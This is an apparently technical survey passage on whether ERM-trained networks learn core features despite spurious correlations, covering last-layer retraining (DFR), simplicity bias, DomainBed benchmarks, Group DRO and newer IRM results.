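These worst-group scores are broadly similar to those of Group DRO. Average accuracy falls because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and the spurious feature helps in the largest groups. The gains are much smaller on the two text datasets than on CelebA. Without an estimate of the best achievable score, it is unclear whether the features or the difficulty of the task limits the gains on text.

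All of these networks were pretrained, so their features don't come only from ERM on the dataset itself. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, DFR reached 85.0% on CelebA but only 53.9% on Waterbirds. Waterbirds is far smaller than CelebA and probably has too few images for a network to learn what birds look like. The Waterbirds results therefore show that ERM keeps and adapts good bird features despite the correlation, but they are weak evidence that it could learn those features from the Waterbirds images alone.

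### The earlier claim that networks ignore complex features

Two studies from 2020 had reached much more pessimistic conclusions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label. They defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. A "linear" feature needs a single threshold. For a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

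Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label, so if the network's predictions change, the network was using that feature. Shuffling the simple linear feature reduced the network's ability to rank positive examples above negative ones to chance. Shuffling all of the complex 5-slab features together changed nothing, even in a dataset with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple feature was removed.

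The same thing happened with images. In Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR dataset, each image shows either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. One of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it could use only the vehicles. Shah and colleagues called this "extreme" simplicity bias and suggested that it could explain poor accuracy out of distribution, if spurious features tend to be simple.

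Their shuffling test measures only the network's output. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead trained linear classifiers on frozen layers to decode an object's shape, texture or colour. Much of this information was present before training, with colour the easiest to decode and texture the hardest. Training a network to predict one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, though usually still decodable above chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was much less so. In two layers of one network, AlexNet, shape was less decodable than before training.

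Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment without images, and its results are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Each input was a string of 32 bits. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature that a linear layer can read, and the other half encoded a hard one that requires an exclusive-or (XOR) computation, which a linear layer cannot perform. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one. The hard feature could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. In this case the problem was in the learned representation, which gave a new final layer almost no information about the hard feature.

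### Dominoes and coloured digits

Kirichenko and colleagues addressed the challenge with Dominoes images, which they modelled on those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image shows a digit, and the lower half, which holds the core feature, shows a digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. They varied how often the top digit matched the label, and trained a ResNet-20 from random weights so that pretraining could not have supplied the core feature.

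With perfect agreement, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, as the 2020 results would predict. But with 95% or even 99% agreement, ERM learned the harder feature. A linear classifier could decode the lower picture from the frozen features almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit on top, even for cars and trucks.

Even where worst-group accuracy was 0%, a new final layer could still decode the 7s and 9s and the clothes with high accuracy, though only accuracy on the 7s and 9s was clearly above the baseline of transfer from zeros and ones. A new final layer could not recover the cars and trucks well, and that is the dataset Shah and colleagues used for their most striking image result.

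Kirichenko and colleagues examined the effect of the correlation in more detail on the five-colour version of Colored MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights and measured its worst-group accuracy before and after DFR.

| Colour agrees with label | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
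| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95% agreement between colour and label, the ERM network is wrong on most images in its worst group, but the refit brings its accuracy to within three points of the 94.5% that ERM reaches when colour and label are unlinked. Above 95%, the features get worse for the task, and at 99.5% the gap after the refit is about 14 points. Even the network trained on perfectly correlated data beats the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, so its features provide useful information about shape. Some of that information may not come from training, because Hermann and Lampinen could also decode shapes from untrained networks.

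### How far the two accounts can be reconciled

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Shah and colleagues tested which features affect the output, but a network can compute a feature that barely affects its output. Their image experiments also used a perfect correlation, so the network did not need to learn anything beyond the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues reproduced the failure under those conditions and said that their results did not contradict it. Their new finding was that the harder feature can often be decoded from the network anyway, and nearly always can be once the training data contain a few exceptions to the correlation.

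Shah and colleagues also tested networks on data where the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that it predicted the label 95% of the time, while the more complex 7-slab features predicted the label perfectly. Small fully connected networks still relied only on the simple feature. They reached up to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but about 95% on test data, so they had evidently memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong instead of learning to classify them from the 7-slab features. Nobody decoded the hidden layers in this test, so the complex features may have been partly present. But Hermann and Lampinen did decode the hidden layers of networks trained with an imperfect easy feature, and the hard feature was missing.

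Exceptions in the training data therefore seem to be necessary for learning some features, but not sufficient for learning all of them. Learning the core feature from the exceptions must also be easier for the network than memorising them. A convolutional network can learn the shape of a 7, a coat or a truck from such exceptions, while a small fully connected network trained on a few hundred bit strings may not learn an XOR. The length of training may matter as well, since Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that the bias towards simple features grows stronger late in training on data with an XOR-like pattern.

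How often real data resemble each case is uncertain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used semi-synthetic datasets because "feature" is hard to define in other data. Dominoes and Colored MNIST have the same limitation. In the more natural datasets, such as CelebA, the correlations are strong but imperfect, and the refit works well.

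### Environments that training never included

A Waterbirds test image combines a kind of bird and a kind of landscape that the network has already seen in training. DomainBed tasks are harder. One, for example, requires a network trained on photographs, art and cartoons to recognise objects in sketches. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how much accuracy on DomainBed improves when only the final layer is refitted with data from the test environment.

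The refit improved test accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over well-tuned ERM, the best method on this benchmark at the time. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all environments, and sometimes did better, but on a few environments it remained about 5 points behind. ERM had therefore learned most of what a linear classifier needs for the new environment, even though the extractor was trained without any examples from it.

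As a control, Rosenfeld and colleagues did the same refit on a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned on the training environments, and its accuracy was poor. The gain therefore can't come only from the number of features, and ERM on the training environments must have made the features more useful for the new environment. But the fine-tuned networks also started from pretrained weights, so the control doesn't show that ERM could have learned equally good features from scratch.

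They inferred that in practice a small amount of labelled data from the new environment would be enough to fit a good final layer. The experiment does not show this, because the refit could use four fifths of the test environment's images. It also does not show how to find the right final layer without such data.

Another of their measurements may explain why that is difficult. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each environment on the same frozen ERM features and measured the cosine similarity between the classifiers' weight vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 on PACS but only from 0.20 to 0.44 on VLCS. Part of the difference may be noise, since with many features, quite different classifiers can fit one environment equally well. Still, the best classifier for one VLCS environment can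 evidently be far from the best for another. In that sense the ERM features are not invariant, although they contain enough information for a single layer fitted on all the environments to do well.

Rosenfeld and colleagues cautioned that "sufficient" features, which allow accurate predictions, need not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, such as the outline of an object. A refitted classifier could be accurate and still depend partly on the wrong things.

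### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such dependence in a medical dataset where the task is to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. In the training photographs, 46% of the benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin near the lesion, and none of the malignant cases do. They pasted patches into images of malignant lesions to create malignant cases with a patch for refitting and testing.

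| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one on which ERM is least accurate, which is malignant lesions without a patch. DFR raises accuracy on this group by more than 21 points, but lowers accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy over all groups, and by that definition DFR raises it from 64.4% to 77.7%.

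Much of this change seems to have little to do with patches. Under ERM, the network recognised malignant lesions about equally well with and without a patch. If it had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done much worse when one was present. Only about 12% of the training images are malignant, but the refit uses equal numbers of each class, and this alone makes the classifier more likely to predict "malignant". For lesions without a patch, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rises only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

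After the refit, accuracy in both classes is considerably higher when a patch is present. This is suspicious because a patch should carry no information about the lesion in balanced data. The pasted patches may look different from the real ones, and the new layer could have learned to tell them apart. These data are therefore a poor test of whether DFR removes the influence of patches.

Le and colleagues also examined the features directly, using activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neuron or a whole network responds to. DFR set 96% of the final-layer weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the neurons it discarded responded mainly to the patch, and some of those it kept responded only to the lesion. This fits the view that ERM had learned the two features at least partly separately. But some of the neurons with large weights responded to the lesion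 when there was no patch in the image and to the patch when there was one.

Neurons like these are an obstacle for last-layer retraining because, when the patch replaces the lesion signal, the neuron has no lesion signal left for the final layer to recover. If the neuron's output were instead the sum of the two signals, the final layer could cancel the patch signal by subtracting another neuron that responds only to patches. The Waterbirds scores were roughly additive in this way. It is unclear how common such neurons are, since the evidence consists of a few examples. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets.

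### Texture and shape

Kirichenko and colleagues themselves reported a case in which retraining the final layer gave only a small part of the improvement from retraining the whole network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people classify by shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the final layer on stylised images, which keep the shapes but lose the original textures, raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the stylised images raised it to 81.4%.

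The new final layer thus produced only about a fifth of the change. This doesn't mean that the standard network had learned no shapes, because shape can be partly decoded from ImageNet networks. Ordinary textures are also of little use for classifying stylised images, so a network trained on such images is unlikely to learn those textures, and a network without texture features is bound to classify by shape more often. Training on stylised images lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures to 60.3%, compared with 65.1% after the refit and 76.0% for the original network.

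### Language models trained on data with little variety

The clearest failure of last-layer retraining comes from *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), which trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences of 50 tokens. Each sequence combined a "fact", a fixed pair of tokens, with one of ten templates, which determined the statistics of the surrounding tokens, the positions of the pair, or both. This design imitates a fact that appears in differently worded sentences.

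Behnia and colleagues varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in. At the lowest diversity, where each fact appeared in only one template, the networks learned these combinations of fact and template perfectly. But when a known fact appeared in an unfamiliar template, they often failed to complete the pair, to put it in the right position or to continue the template's pattern, depending on how the templates differed. More training did not help much.

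To test the features, they froze every layer of such a network except the last, which in a language model turns the final feature vector into a score for every possible next token. They then retrained the last layer on diverse data, in which each fact appeared in nine of the ten templates. Performance on new combinations hardly improved. In the reverse experiment, they kept the features of a network trained on diverse data and fitted a new last layer on the least diverse data. This network generalised perfectly, so the earlier failure came from the features. The good features deteriorated when the whole network continued training on data with little diversity.

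Behnia and colleagues located the problem more precisely by replacing single components. In the variant where the templates differed in both statistics and positions, they took either the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) or the attention patterns from a network trained on diverse data and gave them to another network. The rest of that network could then learn correct positions and statistics from the least diverse data. Recalling facts in new templates also required the final layer of the network trained on diverse data. That layer did not help on its own, so for this task both the features and the final layer had to be fixed.

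The networks had only four layers and feature vectors of 32 numbers, so the result may not carry over to large models trained on natural text. A new final layer also had far fewer features to use than the 2,048 in a ResNet-50, but this can't fully explain the result, because feature vectors of the same width worked well after training on diverse data.

When a fact appears in only one template, no training example separates the fact from the template, just as no example separated the digits from the cars and trucks when they were perfectly correlated. Networks trained with each fact in two templates also made severe errors on new combinations in some variants, but the experiments with a new final layer used only the lowest level of diversity. They therefore don't show whether a few exceptions would make the features recoverable here, as they did in Dominoes.

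## Comparisons of ERM with OOD methods

If OOD methods gave networks better features, they should beat ERM in environments absent from the training data. Researchers first tested this by comparing final accuracy, which needs no probe. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on the seven DomainBed datasets, using ERM and eight OOD methods. Four of these methods, CORAL, DANN, C-DANN (a version of DANN that matches each class separately) and MMD (which uses another measure of distance between distributions), match features across environments. The other four are IRM; Group DRO, with environments as the groups; Mixup, which trains on blends of images from two environments; and MLDG, which imitates a shift by treating some training environments as if they were new.

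Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same networks and data augmentation for every method. They tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters (choices made before training, such as the strength of a penalty) for each method and test environment. They picked the best of the 20 settings by three different rules and repeated the whole study three times. The table gives accuracy in unseen environments, averaged over the seven datasets.

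| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen by leaving one environment out | Chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
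| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beats ERM by as much as one point under any rule. The largest lead is MMD's 0.9 points in the middle column, and it comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where MMD scored 42.6% and ERM 34.2%. On the other six datasets, ERM is slightly ahead, averaging 68.7% to MMD's 68.4%.

ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put this down to a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They added that the older methods might also improve with the same advantages.

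### Why the selection rule matters

In ordinary machine learning, one chooses hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the test data. This is not possible in domain generalisation, because the test environment is supposed to be unknown, so each of the three selection rules makes a different assumption. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out images from the training environments, which makes sense if the test environment resembles them. The second leaves out each training environment in turn, trains a network on the others, and measures its accuracy on the one left out. It then picks the settings with the best average accuracy and retrains on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and test environments are all samples from a wider population of environments. The third uses held-out images from the test environment itself.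 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and they allowed only one evaluation per setting, at the end of training.

Colored MNIST shows how much can depend on this choice. DomainBed averages over three test environments, and in the hardest one the link between colour and label is reversed. But on held-out images from the training environments, a network that predicts from colour is right more often than one that predicts from shape. The first rule therefore favours settings under which the network relies on colour. If IRM's penalty works as intended, accuracy on these images falls and the network is not selected. Leaving one environment out doesn't help, because colour also predicts the label better than shape in the omitted environment. It also leaves IRM with a single training environment, and the penalty needs at least two to compare.

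The results fit this reasoning. Averaged over the three test environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% under the first rule, while IRM scored 36.3% and ERM 34.2% under the second. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can therefore produce a much better network on this dataset, but neither legitimate rule selects it.

Inconsistent tuning can also create a false advantage. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test environment and ERM by leaving one environment out would report a gain of 5.4 points on the DomainBed average. When both are tuned by the same rule, the difference is between $-1.0$ and $+0.3$ points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters.

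The third column is the most useful for judging what the methods can learn, because the selection rule limits them least there. Even there, IRM's lead depends on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it trails ERM by about 1.8 points.

### Later benchmarks

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) raised the average accuracy of tuned ERM on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 68.9% with a ResNet-50, without adding a loss term that compares environments. They trained for longer, returned the validation images to the training set after choosing how long to train, and started from better pretrained weights. They also averaged the network's weights over the course of training, which had the largest effect. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points without this averaging and by 1.3 points without the better starting weights.

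The total gain of 4.7 points is far larger than any lead over ERM in the DomainBed table. The best earlier result in the comparison was 68.1%, from weight averaging combined with MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. CORAL added only 0.3 points to ordinary ERM and 0.4 points to ERM with an earlier form of weight averaging. Adding MIRO to the improved baseline gave only another 0.5 points. A method's improvement over a weak baseline may therefore come from something that ERM could use too.

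These figures all measure accuracy. Better starting weights may well lead to better features, but the comparison doesn't separate the feature extractor's contribution from the final layer's.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, with data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, using either ERM or one of eight specialised methods, and chose hyperparameters on the training environments. The next table compares ERM with whichever method did best on each task.

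| Task | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) |
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) |
| Faults in motors at different speeds (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) |
| Sentiment in videos from different collections (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) |

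Dong and colleagues describe the gains as marginal, which is fair for the first and last rows but not for the 8.3-point gain on motor faults. The 2.0-point gain in the first row is about as large as the variation between runs, and picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results inflates the gain.

The data better support Dong and colleagues' other conclusion, that no method is reliably ahead. MBCD came first on the kitchens and last on the motors, where it was slightly worse than ERM. When they replaced the video and sound encoders with transformers and retested five of the methods, the best gain on the kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. Training ERM on several environments instead of one helped more than any method did, raising accuracy by 8.5 points on the kitchens and 27.3 on the motors, though some of this may come from having more data.

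The specialised methods are also quite different from those in DomainBed. MOOSA adds training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, and MBCD combines weight averaging with training on incomplete inputs. Either could plausibly change the features. JAT, the most similar to DANN, makes it hard to predict the environment from the features. It beat ERM by 0.8 points on the first task, 3.2 on the kitchens and 1.0 on the motors.

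### Do these datasets reward robust features?

One possible explanation for such ties is the choice of datasets. Dropping a spurious feature can improve accuracy only if that feature is misleading in the test environment. Otherwise, the method loses a useful signal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment changes the relationship between image and label. In the other six, the environment changes how the images look but probably doesn't affect which label is correct. They also doubted that some of the tasks were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect labelled cartoons.

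Results from Izmailov and colleagues suggest that datasets differ in how closely worst-group accuracy follows average accuracy. They trained 40 networks of various designs on the WILDS satellite images and found that accuracy in the worst region rose linearly with average accuracy. On such data, improving a network's average accuracy also improves its accuracy in the worst region, so there is little reason to give up a predictive feature. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, with little relation to their average accuracy.

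Pretraining causes a separate problem, because the pretraining data may already include images from the "new" environment. Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each of several datasets and searched for copies in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images of the kind used for pretraining. They found near-exact duplicates for 9% of the images from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none for Terra Incognita, VLCS, satellite images or tissue slides. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned web images, classified PACS with 96.1% accuracy without training on it. ERM++ training raised this only to 96.2%. On Terra Incognita, the same training raised CLIP's accuracy from 23.1% to 59.5%.

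Dong and colleagues found the same contrast. A large CLIP model without further training scored 91.1% on the actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures, about 20 points above the best method in their comparison, but only 33.0% on the kitchens.

So a tie between ERM and OOD methods on PACS is weak evidence about whether a method can remove a spurious feature. The tie still matters to anyone choosing a training method for such data, and proponents of OOD methods had cited results on PACS and similar datasets as evidence of progress. The criticism weakens the case against OOD methods based on these datasets, but it isn't evidence that their features are better.

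### Equal accuracy and equal features

Even on a well-designed benchmark, two networks can have the same accuracy but different features. Suppose ERM and an OOD method both score 70% in a new environment. If refitting the final layer on suitable data raises ERM's accuracy to 80% and the OOD method's to 90%, the OOD method learned features that are more useful to a linear classifier, but its original final layer was too poor for the difference to show in the accuracy.

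This could well have happened on DomainBed. Rosenfeld and colleagues' refit showed that the final layer leaves unused much of what ERM networks have learned there, and it may leave as much or more unused in networks trained by IRM or CORAL. To find out, one would have to apply the same refit to every method.

### Group DRO and reweighting after a refit

Izmailov and colleagues made such a comparison in 2022 for methods that use groups or class sizes. They trained networks with ERM, loss reweighting by class, loss reweighting by group, and Group DRO. They then applied DFR to every network, refitting the final layer on group-balanced held-out data. Five of their six datasets appeared above: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and the WILDS satellite images. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy before and after DFR.

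| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting by group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% → 91.1% | 77.4% → 90.7% | 90.7% → 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% → 89.4% | 83.7% → 89.8% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% → 41.6% | 31.2% → 41.1% | 33.1% → 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% → 72.6% | 62.0% → 71.6% | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% → 78.8% | 74.7% → 77.0% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

The Group DRO figures, and the reweighting figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, come from early stopping, which selects the training checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

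Before DFR, Group DRO led ERM by 21.8 points on Waterbirds, 46.6 on CelebA and 19.4 on CivilComments. After DFR, it trailed ERM by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CivilComments, and led by 1.7 on CelebA. This 1.7-point lead was the largest over ERM after DFR for any method on any of the datasets, and the standard deviation between runs on CelebA was as high as 0.9. Some variants did worse than ERM. Without early stopping, reweighting by group reached only 85.4% on CelebA after DFR, four points less than ERM.

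The tuning favoured Group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues tuned its settings for worst-group accuracy but used fixed settings for ERM. ERM still matched Group DRO after the refit.

DFR also did not improve the best Group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the refit adapts the classifier to later years. Group DRO's own final layer was evidently about as good as one fitted directly to balanced data. On CivilComments, the refitted layer was three points worse than the original, so a DFR score is not an upper limit on what a linear layer can achieve with given features. Using each method's better score, with or without DFR, Group DRO beats ERM by 0.9 to 1.7 points on every dataset in the table except Waterbirds. Part of this small advantage could come from the final layer, but the data don't rule out slightly better features.

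When Izmailov and colleagues trained Group DRO on Waterbirds to the end, without early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, no better than ERM's. The same networks reached 88.2% after DFR. Late in training, the network apparently gives more weight to the background again but keeps most of what it has learned about the birds.

Two features of the set-up limit the conclusion. All the networks started from pretrained weights, so their features may be similar partly because no method changed the pretrained features very much. This is a serious concern on Waterbirds, where the pretrained network already scores 88.2% after DFR. Izmailov and colleagues therefore included the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays, which don't look like the photographs used in pretraining. But Group DRO led ERM by only 1.7 points on the satellite images to begin with, so there was hardly any advantage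 to explain.

The X-rays are also a poor test because the dataset has no known images of healthy patients with a chest drain. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, is the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups, so they fitted the new layer to all the validation data. They also could not use Group DRO, because the training images have no group labels. They measured the percentage chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, for the harder of the two groups of sick patients. Reweighting by class scored 71.3 and ERM 68.8 before the new layer was fitted, and 72.5 and 71.6 afterwards.

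The comparison also concerns only the first meaning of "better features", which is how easily a linear layer can decode the core feature. Group DRO could match ERM on that measure and still have removed some information about backgrounds.

### Dividing the error into four parts

For methods that use environments instead of groups, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, devised a way to locate the cause of a network's errors. They freeze the feature extractor and compare three final layers: the trained layer $\hat w$, the layer $w_{\text{test}}$ that is best for the test environments alone, and the layer $w_{\text{all}}$ that is best for the training and test environments together. With $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ for the average error rates in the two sets of environments, the test error is a sum of four parts:

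$$
\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{test}}(\hat w) ={}& E_{\text{train}}(\hat w) + \big[E_{\text{test}}(w_{\text{test}}) - E_{\text{train}}(\hat w)\big] \\
&+ \big[E_{\text{test}}(w_{\text{all}}) - E_{\text{test}}(w_{\text{test}})\big] + \big[E_{\text{test}}(\hat w) - E_{\text{test}}(w_{\text{all}})\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first part is the error that remains on the training environments, which grows if a penalty is so strong that the network learns little. The second is large when no final layer can separate the classes in the test environments. The third is large when a good final layer exists for the test environments, but no single layer works well for both the test and training environments. The fourth is the extra error from the final layer learned in training. Refitting that layer on data from all the environments, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, would remove only this fourth part.

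In the earlier worked example on Colored MNIST, one extractor outputs both shape and colour, and the other outputs only colour. Both give a classifier that follows colour and is wrong on 90% of the test images, so examining the extractor separately from the classifier reveals a difference that test accuracy does not.

| Part of the test error | Shape and colour | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the training environments | 15 | 15 |
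| Classes not separable in the test environment | −5 | −5 |
| No layer that suits all environments | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong layer chosen in training | 65 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

When both features are available, most of the error comes from the choice of final layer. When only colour is available, most of it comes from the features, but it appears in the third row rather than the second because a layer fitted to the test environment alone can predict the opposite of the colour and be wrong only 10% of the time. This is also why the second part is negative. Galstyan and colleagues note that negative parts can occur when the test environments are easier than the training ones, and that this is rare in practice.

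When they applied the method to domain generalisation algorithms, they found no single main cause of error. Which part of the error was largest depended on the algorithm, the dataset, the penalty strength and even the length of training. This is less tidy than the result for Group DRO, and it means one can't assume the final layer is always at fault.

They also measured how well a classifier could use the features to tell the environments apart, and found two ways that matching features across environments can fail. On Colored MNIST, most of the algorithms made the features similar across the training environments, but the features in the test environment were still different. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from WILDS, an OOD method made the features more similar across all the hospitals but less useful for finding tumours in the unseen hospitals.

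Galstyan and colleagues proved that if the features of each class have the same distribution in all the training and test environments, a classifier that makes no errors in the training environments makes none in the test environments either. However, matching methods can enforce this condition only on the training environments. In further experiments, they kept the features fixed and substantially improved generalisation by changing only how they trained the classifier, even with the most basic algorithms. They suggested that tuning the classifier on top of a rich set of features might be more promising than making the features invariant.

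The evidence about features is uneven. Reweighting and Group DRO have been compared directly with ERM on several datasets, after the same refit. For methods that make features invariant, the evidence is an error decomposition based on the network's internals, and its results vary from case to case. Izmailov and colleagues did not test IRM, V-REx, CORAL or DANN. The DomainBed results for IRM and the feature-matching methods cover only accuracy, as do those for Mixup, MLDG, the additions in ERM++ and the multimodal methods. A tie in accuracy between IRM and ERM does not show that their features are equal.

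### Recent results in favour of OOD methods

Some newer studies report large gains over ERM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on three text tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles by topic and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They added a spurious feature to each dataset in three ways. In the simplest, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment. They also changed 20% of the labels at random to make them harder to predict from the real content. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, the way examples were selected linked the word to the label.

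IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On the book reviews with inserted words, accuracy was 11.7% for ERM and 67.2% for IRM. IRM also did better with a spurious feature that occurs naturally. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies, in data where gender matched the profession's typical gender 99% or 80% of the time. When they reversed this link in the test data, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM.

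None of these gains can come from better features, because both methods trained only a linear layer on top of the same frozen language model, DistilBERT. Grunenwald and colleagues chose this design so that any difference would come from the training objective. The study is good evidence that IRM can find a much better final layer than ERM, without group labels, when the training environments reveal which feature is unstable. It can't show how IRM would affect the features of a network trained end to end, and Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully fine-tuned language models for later work.

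These results probably differ from DomainBed's for at least two reasons. Here the spurious feature varied between the training environments and then reversed, which is the situation IRM was designed for. According to Grunenwald and colleagues' summary, earlier work on text also found that IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres, and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

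The second cause is the selection rule. On validation data that resembled the training data, ERM was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate than IRM in all nine combinations. IRM with a penalty of zero is the same as ERM, so choosing the penalty by accuracy on such data would have favoured zero.

The right penalty also depends on the feature. In another test, Grunenwald and colleagues added one actor's name mostly to positive film reviews and another's mostly to negative ones. A moderate penalty raised accuracy on the shifted test data from 73.9% to 74.5%, while a penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

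*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) does train the features. Its method is meant for data whose distribution drifts over time and which has not been divided into environments. It keeps the training examples in the order they were collected and looks for features in which the drift can't be detected. It measures how close each example's features are to those of its nearest earlier neighbour, then ranks this distance among the earlier ones. If the distribution isn't changing, the ranks are spread evenly. An imaginary gambler bets that the ranks are uneven, and the winnings grow quickly when the distribution shifts. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the winnings, so it favours features that predict the label and give the gambler no advantage.

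Majumdar tested the method on a problem with two input variables, a version of Colored MNIST and a simulated robot that places a block in a bowl. In each case, ERM did much worse when the colours or correlations changed, while the new method kept most of its accuracy. On Colored MNIST it did about as well as IRM, which was given extra information about when the shift occurred. These are small tests built around a known shift. Majumdar also notes that the method can fail if the training data do not vary in the relevant respect. For example, if only the blue and green components of the table's colour change during training, the features may still be sensitive to red.

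In a two-dimensional plot of the Colored MNIST features, examples clustered by colour for the ERM network and by label for the new method's network. In the robot task, the gambler's winnings rose sharply on the ERM features when the table changed colour, but not on the new method's features. Both results suggest that the new method removed colour information from the features, which makes them better in the sense that they lost a spurious feature.

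The plot does not show whether the network trained with the OOD method also learned a shape feature that ERM had missed. Plots of this kind mainly display the most prominent differences between examples, and a network can encode shape clearly while its examples still cluster by colour. Kirichenko and colleagues found such hidden shape information in ERM networks on their own version of the dataset. Refitting the final layer of both networks on digits whose colour is unrelated to the label would settle the question for this experiment, but Majumdar did not include that test.

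## How ERM learns some features and neglects others

The experiments so far examined networks after training. ERM usually learned the core feature alongside the spurious one, but it missed some features, such as Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature and the cars and trucks that always came with the same digit. To explain why ERM learns some features and misses others, theorists have tracked the weights of small networks during training. They use models with one core and one spurious feature, which lets them calculate how fast the network learns each.

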